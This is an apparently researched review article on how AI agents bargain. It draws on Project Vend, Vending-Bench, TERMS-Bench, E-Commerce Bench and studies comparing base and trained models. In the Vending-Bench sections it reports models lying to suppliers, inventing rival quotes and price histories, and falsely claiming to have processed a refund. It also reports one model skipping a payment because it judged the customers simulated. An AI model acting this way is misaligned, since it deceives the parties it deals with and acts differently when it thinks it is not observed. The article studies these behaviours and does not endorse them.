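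Claudius also offered an employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. During a vote on the chief executive's name, it accepted an unsupported claim about how a whole department had voted, then announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected chief executive. These failures have more to do with gullibility and ignorance of the law than with conceding on price.

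Anthropic then handed the system to reporters at the Wall Street Journal. Futurism reports that Claudius started with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live betta fish. It also agreed to replace its AI chief executive with a journalist, according to Blockworks' *The theory and practice of AI companies*. Anthropic suggested that Claudius's behaviour might have deteriorated because its context window, the limited text a model can consider at once, had filled up.

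In its account of phase two, however, Anthropic put more blame on helpfulness than it had before. It suspected that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to act like "a friend who just wants to be nice". Its suspicion deserves some weight because it knows how it trained the models. But it offers no training experiment as support, and a full context window could explain some of the same behaviour.

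Project Vend establishes that an agent instructed to make a profit repeatedly gave money away to real customers over months. How often this would happen in an ordinary shop is unknown. Many of the customers were testing the agent for fun, and by August 2025 all seven machines in Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) were in the offices of AI companies or firms close to the industry.

### Hard bargains in a simulated business

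Andon Labs also runs a simulation of the same kind of business, *Vending-Bench 2*, in which a model starts with $500 and has one simulated year to earn as much as it can from a vending machine. It finds suppliers online and bargains with them by email. Some suppliers try to exploit it with unreasonable prices or bait-and-switch offers, and even the honest ones try to get the most out of their customers. The model is told that it will be judged "solely" on its bank balance at the end.

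Under these conditions, some recent models bargain aggressively and dishonestly. Claude Opus 4.6 told a supplier that it was a loyal customer ordering more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, and won a 40% price cut. But it had ordered from competitors, and it placed only one more order with that supplier, according to Claude World. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that the model also lied to a customer about having processed a refund.

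Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that all three models lied to suppliers. Models often misremember prices, so the company counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda, and its supplier refused its request for $1.00. Opus then told a competing supplier that it currently paid $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. In another run, Opus multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its former distributor's prices.

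Claudius behaved very differently, and not only because it was dealing with customers instead of suppliers. Claude Opus 5 paid customers just $8.54 in refunds across six games of a competitive version of the test, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Andon Labs' earlier post on another model, *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), attributes such misconduct to training environments that reward it. If that is right, later reinforcement learning may have outweighed whatever softness preference training had left. But this explanation is also a conjecture by people who observed only the finished model.

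### Weak bargaining among newer models

Other recent models still bargain badly. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those its predecessor, Opus 4.7, negotiated. It also sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". Apart from some price-fixing with competitors, Andon Labs found none of the deception in Opus 4.8 that it had seen in other recent Claude models.

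In November, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reported similar findings from Andon Labs on Claude Fable 5.2. The model haggled weakly and paid 40% more for the same goods, presumably compared with stronger performers. Its orders were also too small to qualify for wholesale prices.

| Model | Average final balance | Dealings with suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | No lies |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Invented a rival quote |
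| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented rival quotes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Paid about half as much as Opus 4.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Misstated another wholesaler's price |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | Haggled weakly |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Invented price histories |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Lied about its loyalty as a customer |

The balances also depend on stocking, retail prices and luck, and each is an average of only a few runs, so small gaps mean little. But they do show that models that lie don't always earn more, and that a model can behave well without bargaining badly. GPT-6 Astra earned more than any of the models that lied, and Fable 5, which falsely told a supplier that another distributor had quoted less, earned less than Opus 4.7.

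Newer models don't reliably do better either. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5 both earned less than their predecessors, though Andon Labs can't see what changed in their training.

One comparison does hold training constant. When Andon Labs ran Opus 4.8 with its reasoning effort at "High" instead of "Max", it finished with a much higher balance, though still lower than Opus 4.7's. Preference training can't explain the gap between the two settings, because the model was the same. At "Max" it produced about five times as much reasoning text, which filled its context window and forced it to condense its history more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that it lost too much information as a result. The company doesn't say whether the model also got better prices from suppliers at "High". Fable 5 showed no comparable gain at lower effort.

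The models also often recognise the simulation, a weakness that a real shop doesn't have. Fable 5 once reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were simulated, so a model that is ruthless in the simulation might be gentler with real people. Awareness of the test may have had the opposite effect on Fable 5.2, which recalled details from the benchmark's paper and suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that its trading partners were fake. Andon Labs thinks the model's reluctance to take risks explains only part of its poor result, 新智元 reports.

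## Simulated bargaining: how much AI negotiators concede

The reports on Anthropic's shop describe an agent giving money away, but they don't show how much a firmer agent would have earned from the same customers. In a simulation, researchers set both sides' reservation prices, so they can calculate what each deal was worth and whether there should have been one. In recent simulations, models very rarely accept a deal worse than no deal, but they settle almost every time, and many settle for clearly less than they could have had.

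### Deals worse than no deal

Bergemann and colleagues ran a tournament at Yale with five models from 2025: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and DeepSeek-V3. Each played buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 product listings, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. Only 400 of the listings had a zone of possible agreement, meaning a range of prices acceptable to both sides.

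The seller posted a price, the buyer responded, and the two took turns for up to ten rounds. Both could look up the product's past prices, send messages or quit. Offers went through a separate command, so a price mentioned only in a message was not binding. Delay carried no penalty. The instructions required each model to stay within its limit and to calculate its gain before acting. They also recommended opening aggressively, making smaller and smaller concessions, and leaving if the terms were bad. The results therefore show how models bargain with coaching, and a model told only to sell a product might do worse.

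With this help, the models almost always kept to their limits. When there was room for a deal that suited both sides, every model broke its own limit in fewer than 1% of negotiations. When there wasn't, any deal would leave at least one side worse off. In those negotiations, buyers broke their limits at most 0.4% of the time, while the rate for sellers ranged from 0% for o3 to 2.3% for GPT-4.1.

Most of the sellers' failures came against one buyer, o3. When o3 was buying, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5% of the cases without a zone, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%. Each seller faced five buyers equally often, so these losses fully account for the two models' averages of 2.3% and 1.9%, and neither model sold at a loss to any other buyer in those cases. These sales were clear mistakes, made under pressure from an aggressive buyer. Either eagerness to agree or a forgotten limit could explain them.

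*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TERMS-Bench, a test that replaces the opposing model with a program. The program has a hidden limit, a degree of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. Fixed rules decide its prices, and a language model only puts its decisions into words. Thirteen models each played 1,800 negotiations, and in 600 of these no price was within both sides' limits. Twelve models never closed a deal in those 600 cases, and Qwen3.6-Plus closed about one. Some models, such as GLM-5.1, did break their own limits, but the talks still ended without a deal.

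Models do much worse when nobody tells them which deals are bad. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) had 18 models run online stores for a simulated year, five times each, starting with ¥100,000. The models bought stock from 576 suppliers, 152 of them fraudulent. Some fraudulent suppliers had inflated minimum prices, so any deal with them meant overpaying. Others charged normal prices but delivered too little or sent defective goods. The share of spending on orders that went to fraudulent suppliers ranged from 0.12% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 20.11% for Qwen3.5-Plus.

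Many of these purchases were mistakes, because an honest supplier would have been better. But they are weak evidence of agreeableness, since an agent can't predict a short delivery from the price and the simulation never identifies the supplier behind a bad lot. GPT-5.6 Sol spent 18.48% of its order money on frauds and still earned more than any other model.

### Settling almost every time

In TERMS-Bench, when some deal was acceptable to both sides, twelve of the thirteen models closed at least 95% of their negotiations, while the older and smaller GPT-4o-mini closed 52%. In E-Commerce Bench, the models completed 12,060 negotiations with honest suppliers. Of these, 73 ended without a deal, 72 of them because the model refused. Every model reached a deal in at least 96% of these negotiations.

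In TERMS-Bench and the Yale tournament, agents were right to settle, even though such figures look like agreement bias. A failed negotiation earned the agent nothing, and it had no other buyer or seller to turn to, so any price inside its limit was better than leaving. An ideal bargainer would also close nearly every deal. In the Yale tournament, o3 earned the most and had the highest deal rate in both roles.

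E-Commerce Bench is different because every product category has at least seven honest suppliers. An agent that gets a poor price can try another supplier, though this uses up some of its working day, so refusing could often be wise. Agents refused in only 72 of 12,060 sessions, but they also walked away from another 10.9% by opening them and never returning.

The agents also bought little from the toughest suppliers. The hardest of six bargaining types made up 11% of the honest suppliers (48 of 424) but received only 4.8% of the money spent on honest suppliers. Each of the five easier types received at least 14%. So the settlement rate was near-perfect partly because the agents chose which talks to finish.

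Even the count of failed talks can be wrong. Albayaydh and Zhao had two Llama models bargain over two goods, and the models reached agreement in 90 to 100% of trials, depending on the model and the rules. The researchers read the three apparent failures in one set of 30 and found that two were agreements. The software had missed them because the agent hadn't written "ACCEPT" on its own line.

### How much of the surplus they get

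If settling was usually right, a soft negotiator loses money by accepting a worse price. Models differed widely in the Yale results for listings with a zone of possible agreement. The surplus shares cover only closed deals.

| Model | Share as buyer | Deal rate as buyer | Share as seller | Deal rate as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 98.0% | 77.0% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 96.7% | 72.6% | 91.7% |
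| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | about 94% | 49.6% | about 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 94.0% | 57.7% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 86.4% | 57.6% | 94.9% |

Buyers averaged 37% of the surplus and sellers 63%, probably because the seller names the first price, so a buyer's low share is partly a result of the rules. The table also can't show that language models as a group are weak negotiators. It can only rank them against each other, because any surplus one model gives up goes to another.

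A fixed counterpart avoids this problem. Zhang and colleagues knew the rules their program followed, so they could calculate how much the best strategy would earn against it. The twelve stronger models earned between 57% and 77% of that amount. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro closed 99.9% of its deals and got 52% of the surplus on each, while Claude Opus 4.6 closed 99.3% and got 70%. For the seller with a cost of 60 and a buyer who would pay 100, those shares correspond to prices of about 81 and 88.

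This is good evidence that models settle for less than they could get. But all twelve captured more than half of the surplus, so they did better than the program they were bargaining with and were weak only compared with an ideal strategy. They also beat three simple rules that the researchers ran for comparison. A rule that gave up 30% of the remaining distance to its limit in each round earned 39% of the surplus, while one that gave up 1% earned 27%, so conceding more slowly did not reliably earn more against this counterpart.

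In E-Commerce Bench, the bargaining range runs from the price at which the agent can resell a product down to the supplier's hidden minimum. Kimi K2.6 kept the smallest share of this range, 0.596, and Claude Opus 4.7 kept the largest, 0.811. Accepting a supplier's opening quote already scores 0.50, so Kimi K2.6 gained only about 19% of the remaining half by bargaining, and Opus 4.7 about 62%.

One supplier, for example, quoted ¥149.81 for a product that resold at ¥199.75, and had a hidden minimum of ¥101.27. At their average shares, Kimi would pay about ¥141 and Opus 4.7 about ¥120. Kimi accepted opening quotes unchanged more often than any other model, and Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Fable 5 never did. Accepting a first quote without a counteroffer is the clearest mistake in these data, because a counteroffer took only half an hour of simulated time.

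The rankings shift from one test to another. Opus 4.7 did much better than Opus 4.6 in E-Commerce Bench (0.811 against 0.649) but slightly worse in TERMS-Bench, although Fan and colleagues based the E-Commerce Bench suppliers on the TERMS-Bench design. The gap between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 is more consistent. Opus 4.8 scored only 0.662 in E-Commerce Bench, and Andon Labs found that it paid suppliers far more than Opus 4.7 did. Both models are finished assistants from the same company, so the difference must come from something more specific than whether a model has had assistant training.

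### The accommodating buyer

Bergemann and colleagues give Gemini 2.5 Flash as the example of an accommodating style in their Yale tournament. Counting only valid deals, they measured how much of the gap between a model's previous offer and its limit the model conceded in each round. As a buyer, Flash conceded 67% on average, the most of any model, while o3 conceded 47%. If a buyer with a limit of 100 opened at 60, its next offer would be about 87 at Flash's rate and 79 at o3's.

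Flash got the smallest surplus share of the five buyers and also closed the fewest deals. A buyer that moves quickly toward its limit shows the seller how much it can pay, which easily explains the low share. The low deal rate is more surprising, because Flash should have closed more deals than the other buyers if its concessions came from a tendency to agree.

One possible explanation is that Flash ran out of room to concede. After two moves at Flash's rate, only 11% of the original distance is left, so the buyer has almost nothing more to offer and may quit while the seller is still lowering the price. The other results fit this explanation. Flash negotiated for the fewest rounds, 5.7 on average, and its deal rate fell to 80% for buyers with fairly low limits, who usually have little room to bargain. These results suggest bad pacing more than agreement bias.

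Flash was also an ordinary seller, with almost the same surplus share as GPT-4.1. A general tendency to please the counterpart should have hurt it as both buyer and seller, although selling was easier under these rules. The finding comes from only one of five models, and no experiment tested whether Flash would do better if it conceded more slowly.

The size of a negotiator's concessions is a poor guide to how soft it is. o3, the toughest seller, gave up 55% of the gap between its asking price and its cost each round, more than any other seller, and still took 77% of the surplus. It did well despite these concessions because it opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs. With a cost of 60, o3 would start at 182 and drop to about 115 after one round, close to where the others would start.

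### Friendly words from the other side

TERMS-Bench includes a better test of whether a pleasant manner makes models concede. The program negotiates in six styles. In two of them, its messages accurately hint at its stance by sounding warmer when it is conciliatory and more pressing when it is aggressive. Two other styles set prices the same way but mute the hints. The wording never changes the price the program has chosen, so an agent loses nothing by ignoring the hints but could gain by using them.

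All thirteen models did worse with the hints. The loss ranged from 0.9 points of surplus share for GPT-5.4 to 6.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, and it was statistically significant for nine models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that warm messages led the models to concede too much and that pressure made their play brittle.

This result comes closest of all the simulation results to the behaviour the training theory predicts, because the models gave up money in response to manner alone. However, the effect is modest, since a loss of 6.3 percentage points on a surplus of 40 is only about 2.5. Opus 4.6, one of the two models that lost most to the hints, still captured more surplus overall than any other model. The loss also shrank for all eleven models that bargained over real Amazon products, where they could see a market price. People also return kindness, so a base model might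 have learned the same response from human text.

### Generous trades without conversation

Agents also make concessions when they can't talk to each other. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), groups of three players traded coloured chips. Each player started with ten chips of each colour. Green chips were worth $0.50 to everyone, while every other colour had a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for each player. In each turn one player proposed a swap and the other two accepted or declined. After nine turns, the players kept any value they had gained.

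The researchers recruited 216 people for 144 games, then repeated the games with two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also wrote a Bayesian agent, a program that estimates the other players' values from their decisions and proposes the swap with the highest expected gain. People played only with people, and each kind of machine played only with its own kind.

The Bayesian agents achieved 74 to 80% of the largest possible total gain. In the games with three colours, GPT-4o achieved 62% and the human players 59%. Gemini did worse, at 42 to 45%. People usually offered about as many chips as they asked for, whereas the models often offered more, occasionally five for one. Many of the models' proposals would have gained them little or even cost them money. Other copies of the model usually accepted them.

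Some of these trades were mistakes. A player who gives five green chips for one blue chip loses at least $1.50, because no chip is worth more than $1.00. But giving up more chips than you get isn't always a bad trade, since five red chips worth $0.10 each are worth the same as one blue chip worth $0.50. A better measure is how often a trade stopped a player from making a more profitable one later. Qian and colleagues found that this happened often to GPT-4o, which committed its chips early.

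Generosity did the group little harm, since a chip that one player gave up for too little went to another player in the same group. The experiment didn't test how a generous model would fare among Bayesian agents, which is the question that matters to a principal.

These players exchanged no messages, so they couldn't express friendliness or disappointment in words. That makes it harder to explain the generous offers as a reaction to a conversational partner, though a model could still have learned to avoid rejection in general. The researchers suggest three causes: training on cooperative dialogue, caution without feedback, and a learned dislike of unequal outcomes. They say the real cause remains unclear.

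The experiment by Albayaydh and Zhao shows how a disappointing result can leave no trace of who conceded. Two agents divided 100 units each of goods A and B. The first agent valued each unit of A at 2 and each unit of B at 1, and the second had the opposite values. If the first agent gets *a* units of A and *b* units of B, their joint value is

$$2a + b + (100 - a) + 2(100 - b) = 300 + a - b$$

The maximum combined value is 400, when each agent takes all of the good it prefers. Without a structured protocol, the two Llama models reached deals worth 75% and 76% of that on average. Any deal in which *a* equals *b* gives exactly 75%, whether the agents split both goods evenly or the first agent takes everything. The averages therefore show that the agents missed profitable trades between the two goods, but not how they divided the value or whether they fell back on a fairness norm. Agreeing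 was still better than failing to agree, which the researchers scored as zero.

### Giving money away in a division game

Simple division games remove most of the strategy from bargaining. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum, and both get nothing if the responder rejects the offer. The proposer only has to judge which offers the responder would refuse, since there are no later rounds to plan for. People's offers usually average a little over 40%, and an even split is the most common. An offer above half is hard to justify as strategy or as fairness, since responders would almost always accept an even split, which is already equal.

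Some models make such offers anyway. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026), a University of Chicago working paper, tested six models with sums from $10 to $10,000. The models' average offers ranged from 7.5% of the sum for GPT-5 mini to 67.9% for Llama 3.2, a small model with 3 billion parameters. Mistral 7B offered 62.3% on average. The larger Llama 3.3 averaged 44.1%, close to the human figure, but its answers varied widely.

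The researchers varied whether the model played for itself or advised a human, and whether the responder was a human or another AI. When Llama 3.3 played for itself against an AI, it gave away an estimated 92% of the $10 in the simpler statistical model, and nearly all of it in the model that included an interaction between the two factors. Its offers were about 72 percentage points lower on average when it advised a human. DeepSeek's model and GPT-5 mini also gave away less when advising, by 13 and 10 points.

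We would expect this result if models try to please their user, because the adviser's user gets the money. It supports the idea that a model bargains harder when it knows whom it is working for. The generous offers Llama 3.3 made on its own behalf also look less worrying, because a model has no use for $10 and giving it away hurts no one it is working for.

This explanation doesn't apply to the two small models. The fitted averages imply that Mistral would advise a human splitting $10 to give away about 70%, and the small Llama would advise giving away more than 80%. Following that advice would cost the user $2 to $3 compared with an even split. Agreeableness could explain this, but models this small may also misunderstand the game or mix up the amounts to keep and to give.

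Larger sums made four of the six models less generous. The fitted line for the small Llama falls from 83% at $10 to about 44% at $10,000, and the line for Llama 3.3 falls from 57% to 29%. Gemma became more generous, and GPT-5 mini didn't change. In theory, the size of the sum shouldn't matter to a player who only wants money. The four models seem more willing to be generous when it costs them little, so a test with small sums may exaggerate what they would give away in a serious negotiation.

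Four models also offered more to human responders than to AI ones. DeepSeek's model offered humans 27 points more, the small Llama 13, and GPT-5 mini and Mistral about 7 each. Gemma offered humans 24 points less. Offering humans more is partly good strategy for a model that otherwise offers little, because people often reject low offers, but it can't be for the small Llama, which already gave away more than half.

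Araujo and Uhlig suspect that RLHF made some models too polite. But they tested no base models, and GPT-5 mini, which offered the least, is also an assistant. Their results show that assistants can range from stingy to extremely generous, and that the same model can be either, depending on whose money it is.

### Models that bargain too hard

Some research finds the opposite of softness. *LLM Rationalis?* reports that models anchor at extremes regardless of their leverage. A seller with only one interested buyer should ask for less than a seller with many, so a model that opens at the same price in both cases is failing to adjust to its leverage, which is a different problem from being too agreeable. A model that opens with an extreme demand can still concede most of it later.

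*Who Should Know What?*, from November 2026, studies newer models. Markets of these agents became less efficient when the agents saw the other side's valuations. If the agents were mainly trying to reach agreement, this information should have helped them find prices both sides could accept. One reading is that they used it to demand too much, rather than conceding too much, and lost some worthwhile trades as a result.

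Together with o3's results at Yale, these findings make it hard to claim that language models in general concede too much. Some models still do. Kimi K2.6 accepted opening quotes it could have improved, and the small Llama gave away most of the money in a game with no bargaining. It remains to be explained why some assistants concede too much and others don't, and why the same model can be firm in one role and soft in another.

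### One concession, several causes

The same concession can have several causes. Suppose the seller with a cost of 60 opens at 95, the buyer bids 65, and the seller immediately drops to 80. A model that tends to avoid disappointing the buyer might do this, but so might one that habitually splits the difference, since 80 is halfway between the two offers. If the seller has estimated the buyer's limit at 100, 80 is also the fair price, halfway between that limit and the seller's cost. If it has wrongly estimated the limit at 82, 80 would seem like a good result. And a model whose training rewarded closing deals, as in the Yale team's own training runs, might drop to 80 to close quickly.

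The recorded offers and the 50% share of the surplus are the same in every case. More negotiations of the same kind would make the average more precise but would not show which cause produced it.

The same problem arises in E-Commerce Bench's results on repeat orders. When agents bought an item again from the same honest supplier, 16 of the 18 models tended to pay more than the best price they had already negotiated, and by a wider margin than if their own past prices had come in random order. Agents that give in to whoever they are talking to would show this pattern, but so would agents that had forgotten the earlier price, and the simulation deletes old messages to make room for new ones. Agents could save prices in a separate memory, but only 2.1% of their actions used it. Fan and colleagues couldn't tell whether the cause was lost messages, too little use of the memory or a failure to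 learn from experience.

The models in the Yale tournament, TERMS-Bench, E-Commerce Bench, and the chip-trading and money-dividing experiments were all finished products. None of these experiments tested an earlier version of the same model, from before its preference training, so they don't show whether that version would have held out for 88.

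## Comparisons of models before and after preference training

Several developers of open models publish the checkpoints needed to run the same bargaining test on a model before and after preference training. However, we have not found an experiment in which the two versions bargain over a price with the same counterpart. The nearest studies compare how well base models and their trained versions predict what people do in negotiations, or have both versions play other games. In these studies, training changes the models' choices a great deal but does not consistently make them concede more, and much of the change comes before preference training begins.

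### Predicting what people accept

The largest comparison is *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, by Eilam Shapira, Moshe Tennenholtz and Roi Reichart of the Technion in Israel. They matched 120 base models with finished versions, which they call aligned, from the same developers, and tested how well each model predicted 10,050 decisions people made in multi-round games.

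Of these decisions, 1,788 came from a bargaining game in which two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money. Another 1,182 came from a price negotiation in which a person could accept the current price, reject it, or leave to trade with an outsider for no gain. The rest came from a persuasion game between a seller and a buyer (3,180) and from two repeated games, one of them the prisoner's dilemma, in which players choose between two moves each round (3,900). The people were all playing against language models, though nobody had confirmed this to them.

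The models being compared predicted people's decisions rather than playing the game themselves. For each decision, the researchers gave a model the rules and the history of the game, followed by the start of a line recording what the person decided. They then read off the probabilities the model assigned to the possible next words. If it gave "accept" 0.54 and "reject" 0.36, its predicted chance of acceptance was 0.54/(0.54 + 0.36), or 60%. The version whose predictions correlated more closely with the actual decisions won the comparison.

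Two filters removed unreliable pairs from each type of game. Both models had to put an average of at least 80% of their probability on words for valid decisions, and at least one had to reach a correlation of 0.3. Base models won 213 of the 235 remaining comparisons.

| Game | All rounds (base : aligned) | First round | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 : 4 | 32 : 61 | 82 : 4 |
| Price negotiation | 25 : 1 | 33 : 39 | 56 : 1 |
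| Persuasion | 32 : 4 | 23 : 30 | 31 : 8 |
| Repeated two-move games | 81 : 13 | – | – |

Only 26 of the 120 pairs passed the filters in the price negotiation. The base models still won that game by 94 pairs to 26 without any filter, so the result doesn't depend on the filters. But even the winners were not good predictors. In the price negotiation, at least one model reached a correlation of 0.4 in only three pairs.

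### Where aligned models predict better

Aligned models did better in the first round, before the players had any history with each other, but the lead is statistically clear only in bargaining. They also won 57 of 71 comparisons on a separate set of games that people played only once, and 62 of 90 on choices between two lotteries, which involve no opponent.

The researchers conclude that alignment gives models a "normative bias". An aligned model predicts what people ought to do. This works well in simple situations but badly once people start to bluff, retaliate and return favours. General damage from training can't explain the pattern, since a damaged model should have done worse than the original in simple situations too.

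"Normative", however, has two meanings here. It can mean behaviour that raters approve of, such as being cooperative and fair, and a model drawn toward that behaviour could be a soft bargainer. It can also mean what game theory recommends, and a model drawn toward that could be a hard bargainer. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, for example, the Nash equilibrium (the combination of choices from which no player gains by switching alone) is for both players to betray each other. Across the one-shot games, the aligned models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.41 with the Nash equilibrium, compared with 0.28 for the base models.

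The one-shot result also has an unexplained discrepancy. The appendix lists each model's correlation with human choices in those games, all roughly between −0.13 and 0.16. None of these pairs would have passed the 0.3 filter, so either the researchers didn't apply it there or they calculated the table differently. The first-round results are better evidence of a reversal because they come from the same games as the main finding.

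### Changing the prompt

When both versions received the same format, base models led by 5.0 to 1 with plain text and 5.3 to 1 with the chat format. The researchers also tried many other prompt wordings, ten of which produced enough usable data in bargaining and price negotiation. Across those ten, base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons. They won 100 of 106 when the prompt told the model to maximize personal gain, and 98 of 102 when it stressed fairness.

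These results don't show that an instruction can't remove the effect of training. A selfish prompt should improve predictions only if the people were selfish, and a model that fully obeyed it might predict them worse. The number of wins also doesn't show how much the prompt changed the aligned models' predictions. Measuring that would require their average predicted acceptance with and without the prompt.

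### Why correlation can't measure softness

The study does not report those averages, which is its main limitation as evidence about negotiators. Suppose a person selling an item refuses offers of 70 and 75 and accepts offers of 80 and 85. A base model estimates a 40% chance of acceptance for the first two offers and 60% for the other two. Its aligned version estimates 70% and 90%. The average estimate is 50% for the base model and 80% for the aligned one, yet both models' estimates correlate perfectly with the person's decisions. Estimates of 10% and 30% would also correlate perfectly.

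A poor correlation is just as ambiguous. In the bargaining game, the base version of Llama 3 70B had a correlation of 0.35 and the aligned version −0.36. The aligned version tended to give higher chances of acceptance to offers that people turned down. It may have expected people to accept bad offers, to refuse good ones, or both. The appendices give correlations for every pair and the share of probability on valid answers, but not the predicted acceptance rates. These are the easiest missing evidence to obtain, since the researchers could calculate them from predictions they already have. They would still measure what a model expects people to accept, which is different from what it would accept on a principal's behalf.

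*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families on records of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. It scored each model by the probability the model gave to what the person did. This measure does respond to the average, so a model that expected too much agreement would lose points. Finished models scored worse than their base versions in nearly every comparison, but the differences were small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. In the Qwen family, the gap for instruction-tuned models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

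Preference collapse, described earlier, could produce such a gap, because a model that always gives the same answer is a poor match for people who vary. But Binz and colleagues found that the finished models also picked the most common human answer less often than the base models did, which preference collapse alone should not cause. Their score, like the correlation, measures the size of the error but not its direction.

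They also tested Centaur, a model that its developers had fine-tuned on data from human experiments. After the fine-tuning, it was better at predicting people's behavior on tasks it had never seen. So whether further training makes a model less like people depends on what the training rewards.

### Base and trained models in social dilemmas

In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested three checkpoints from each of seven open model families: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, and the model after further preference training or reinforcement learning. They had copies of each checkpoint play one another for 200 rounds, with instructions to earn as many points as possible in the long run.

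None of the seven games involves haggling. In the public-goods game, each player keeps a point or puts it into a pool, which the game multiplies and shares equally among everyone. With three players and a multiplier of 1.8, a contributed point returns 0.6 to each player, so the contributor loses 0.4 and the other two gain 1.2 between them. If everybody contributes, each player ends the round with 1.8 points instead of 1. In the donation game, a player gives up points so that the others receive some, and gets nothing back directly.

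On average, models cooperated less after assistant training, whereas a general urge to please should have made them cooperate more. When the models could see the last 40 rounds, base models donated 54% of the time, fine-tuned models 14% and the final checkpoints 10%. Contributions to the pool fell from 58% to 38% and then to 37%. Nearly all of the fall in both games happened during supervised fine-tuning.

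These averages hide large differences between families. The table gives cooperation rates averaged over the four main payoff settings of each game.

| Family | Pool: base | Pool: fine-tuned | Pool: final | Donation: base | Donation: fine-tuned | Donation: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 100% | 38% | 36% | 100% | 10% | 5% |
| DeepSeekMath | 99% | 36% | 4% | 96% | 9% | 4% |
| Tülu 3 | 98% | 38% | 30% | 89% | 14% | 6% |
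| Zephyr | 48% | 54% | 89% | 48% | 27% | 15% |
| InternLM2 | 37% | 39% | 46% | 42% | 31% | 35% |
| Nemotron | 16% | 53% | 41% | 1% | 4% | 3% |
| OLMo 3 | 10% | 7% | 13% | 2% | 0% | 1% |

The first three base models contributed almost every time, whether a contributed point returned 0.4 or 0.8. That looks more like a text predictor repeating one answer than like generosity. These three families account for all of the average decline in the public-goods game. In the other four families, the final checkpoint contributed more than the base model, though only slightly more in OLMo 3.

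The step from the fine-tuned to the final checkpoint is the most relevant to the claim about preference training. DeepSeekMath should be left out here because its last stage was reinforcement learning on mathematics. In Zephyr, which used DPO, this step raised contributions from 54% to 89% but cut donations from 27% to 15%. A general tendency to please others can't explain both changes. Across all seven families, the last step changed contributions by an average of −0.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 20 points between families, so there was no consistent effect.

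One result fits the theory. When a model made a single decision with no history, preference training raised contributions to the pool in the public-goods game by 8.6 points on average, and model families varied much less. But the same comparison showed no clear increase in the other games, so the result could be specific to that game or due to chance.

Liu and colleagues found that letting models see 40 past rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by about 1 point in base models, 8 points after supervised fine-tuning and 11 points at the final checkpoint. Models that please whoever they are talking to might instead be expected to cooperate more as an interaction goes on. The researchers suggest that one player's refusal to cooperate may provoke another's, and that trained models may be slower to resume cooperation.

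The game most like naming a price is the traveler's dilemma. Two players each claim an amount, and both receive the lower claim. The player who claimed less also gets a bonus, and the other pays a penalty. Each player therefore gains by slightly undercutting the other, but if both keep doing it, they end up with almost nothing. On average, base models claimed about 40% of the way from the lowest to the highest amount, fine-tuned models 67% and final models 62%. So training made the models more ambitious and less inclined to undercut, and most of the change again came with imitation.

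### One family through seven stages

Liu and colleagues tested four more Nemotron checkpoints after RLHF. The table gives average cooperation across five games, with a slightly different set of payoffs.

| Checkpoint | Single decision | Repeated play, 40 rounds visible |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 55% | 46% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40% | 45% |
| RLHF | 56% | 39% |
| Reinforcement learning on following instructions | 67% | 53% |
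| On mathematics | 66% | 54% |
| On programming | 61% | 53% |
| On software repair | 62% | 52% |

RLHF raised cooperation by 16 points in single decisions and lowered it by 7 points in repeated play. The next stage, which rewarded the model for obeying explicit instructions about its answers, raised cooperation in both settings. Someone who compared only the first and last rows would find that training made the model somewhat more cooperative and might attribute this to RLHF, even though RLHF lowered cooperation in repeated play.

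### A response to the word "Cooperate"

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, studied a smaller model, Llama 3 8B, as it chose between "Cooperate" and "Defect" in a prisoner's dilemma. They used the logit lens, which converts the model's internal state after each layer into the answer it would give if it stopped there. In the base model, the probability of "Cooperate" rose to about 99% and stayed high. In the instruction-tuned version, it rose to 95% in the late layers, but the final layer lowered it to 39%.

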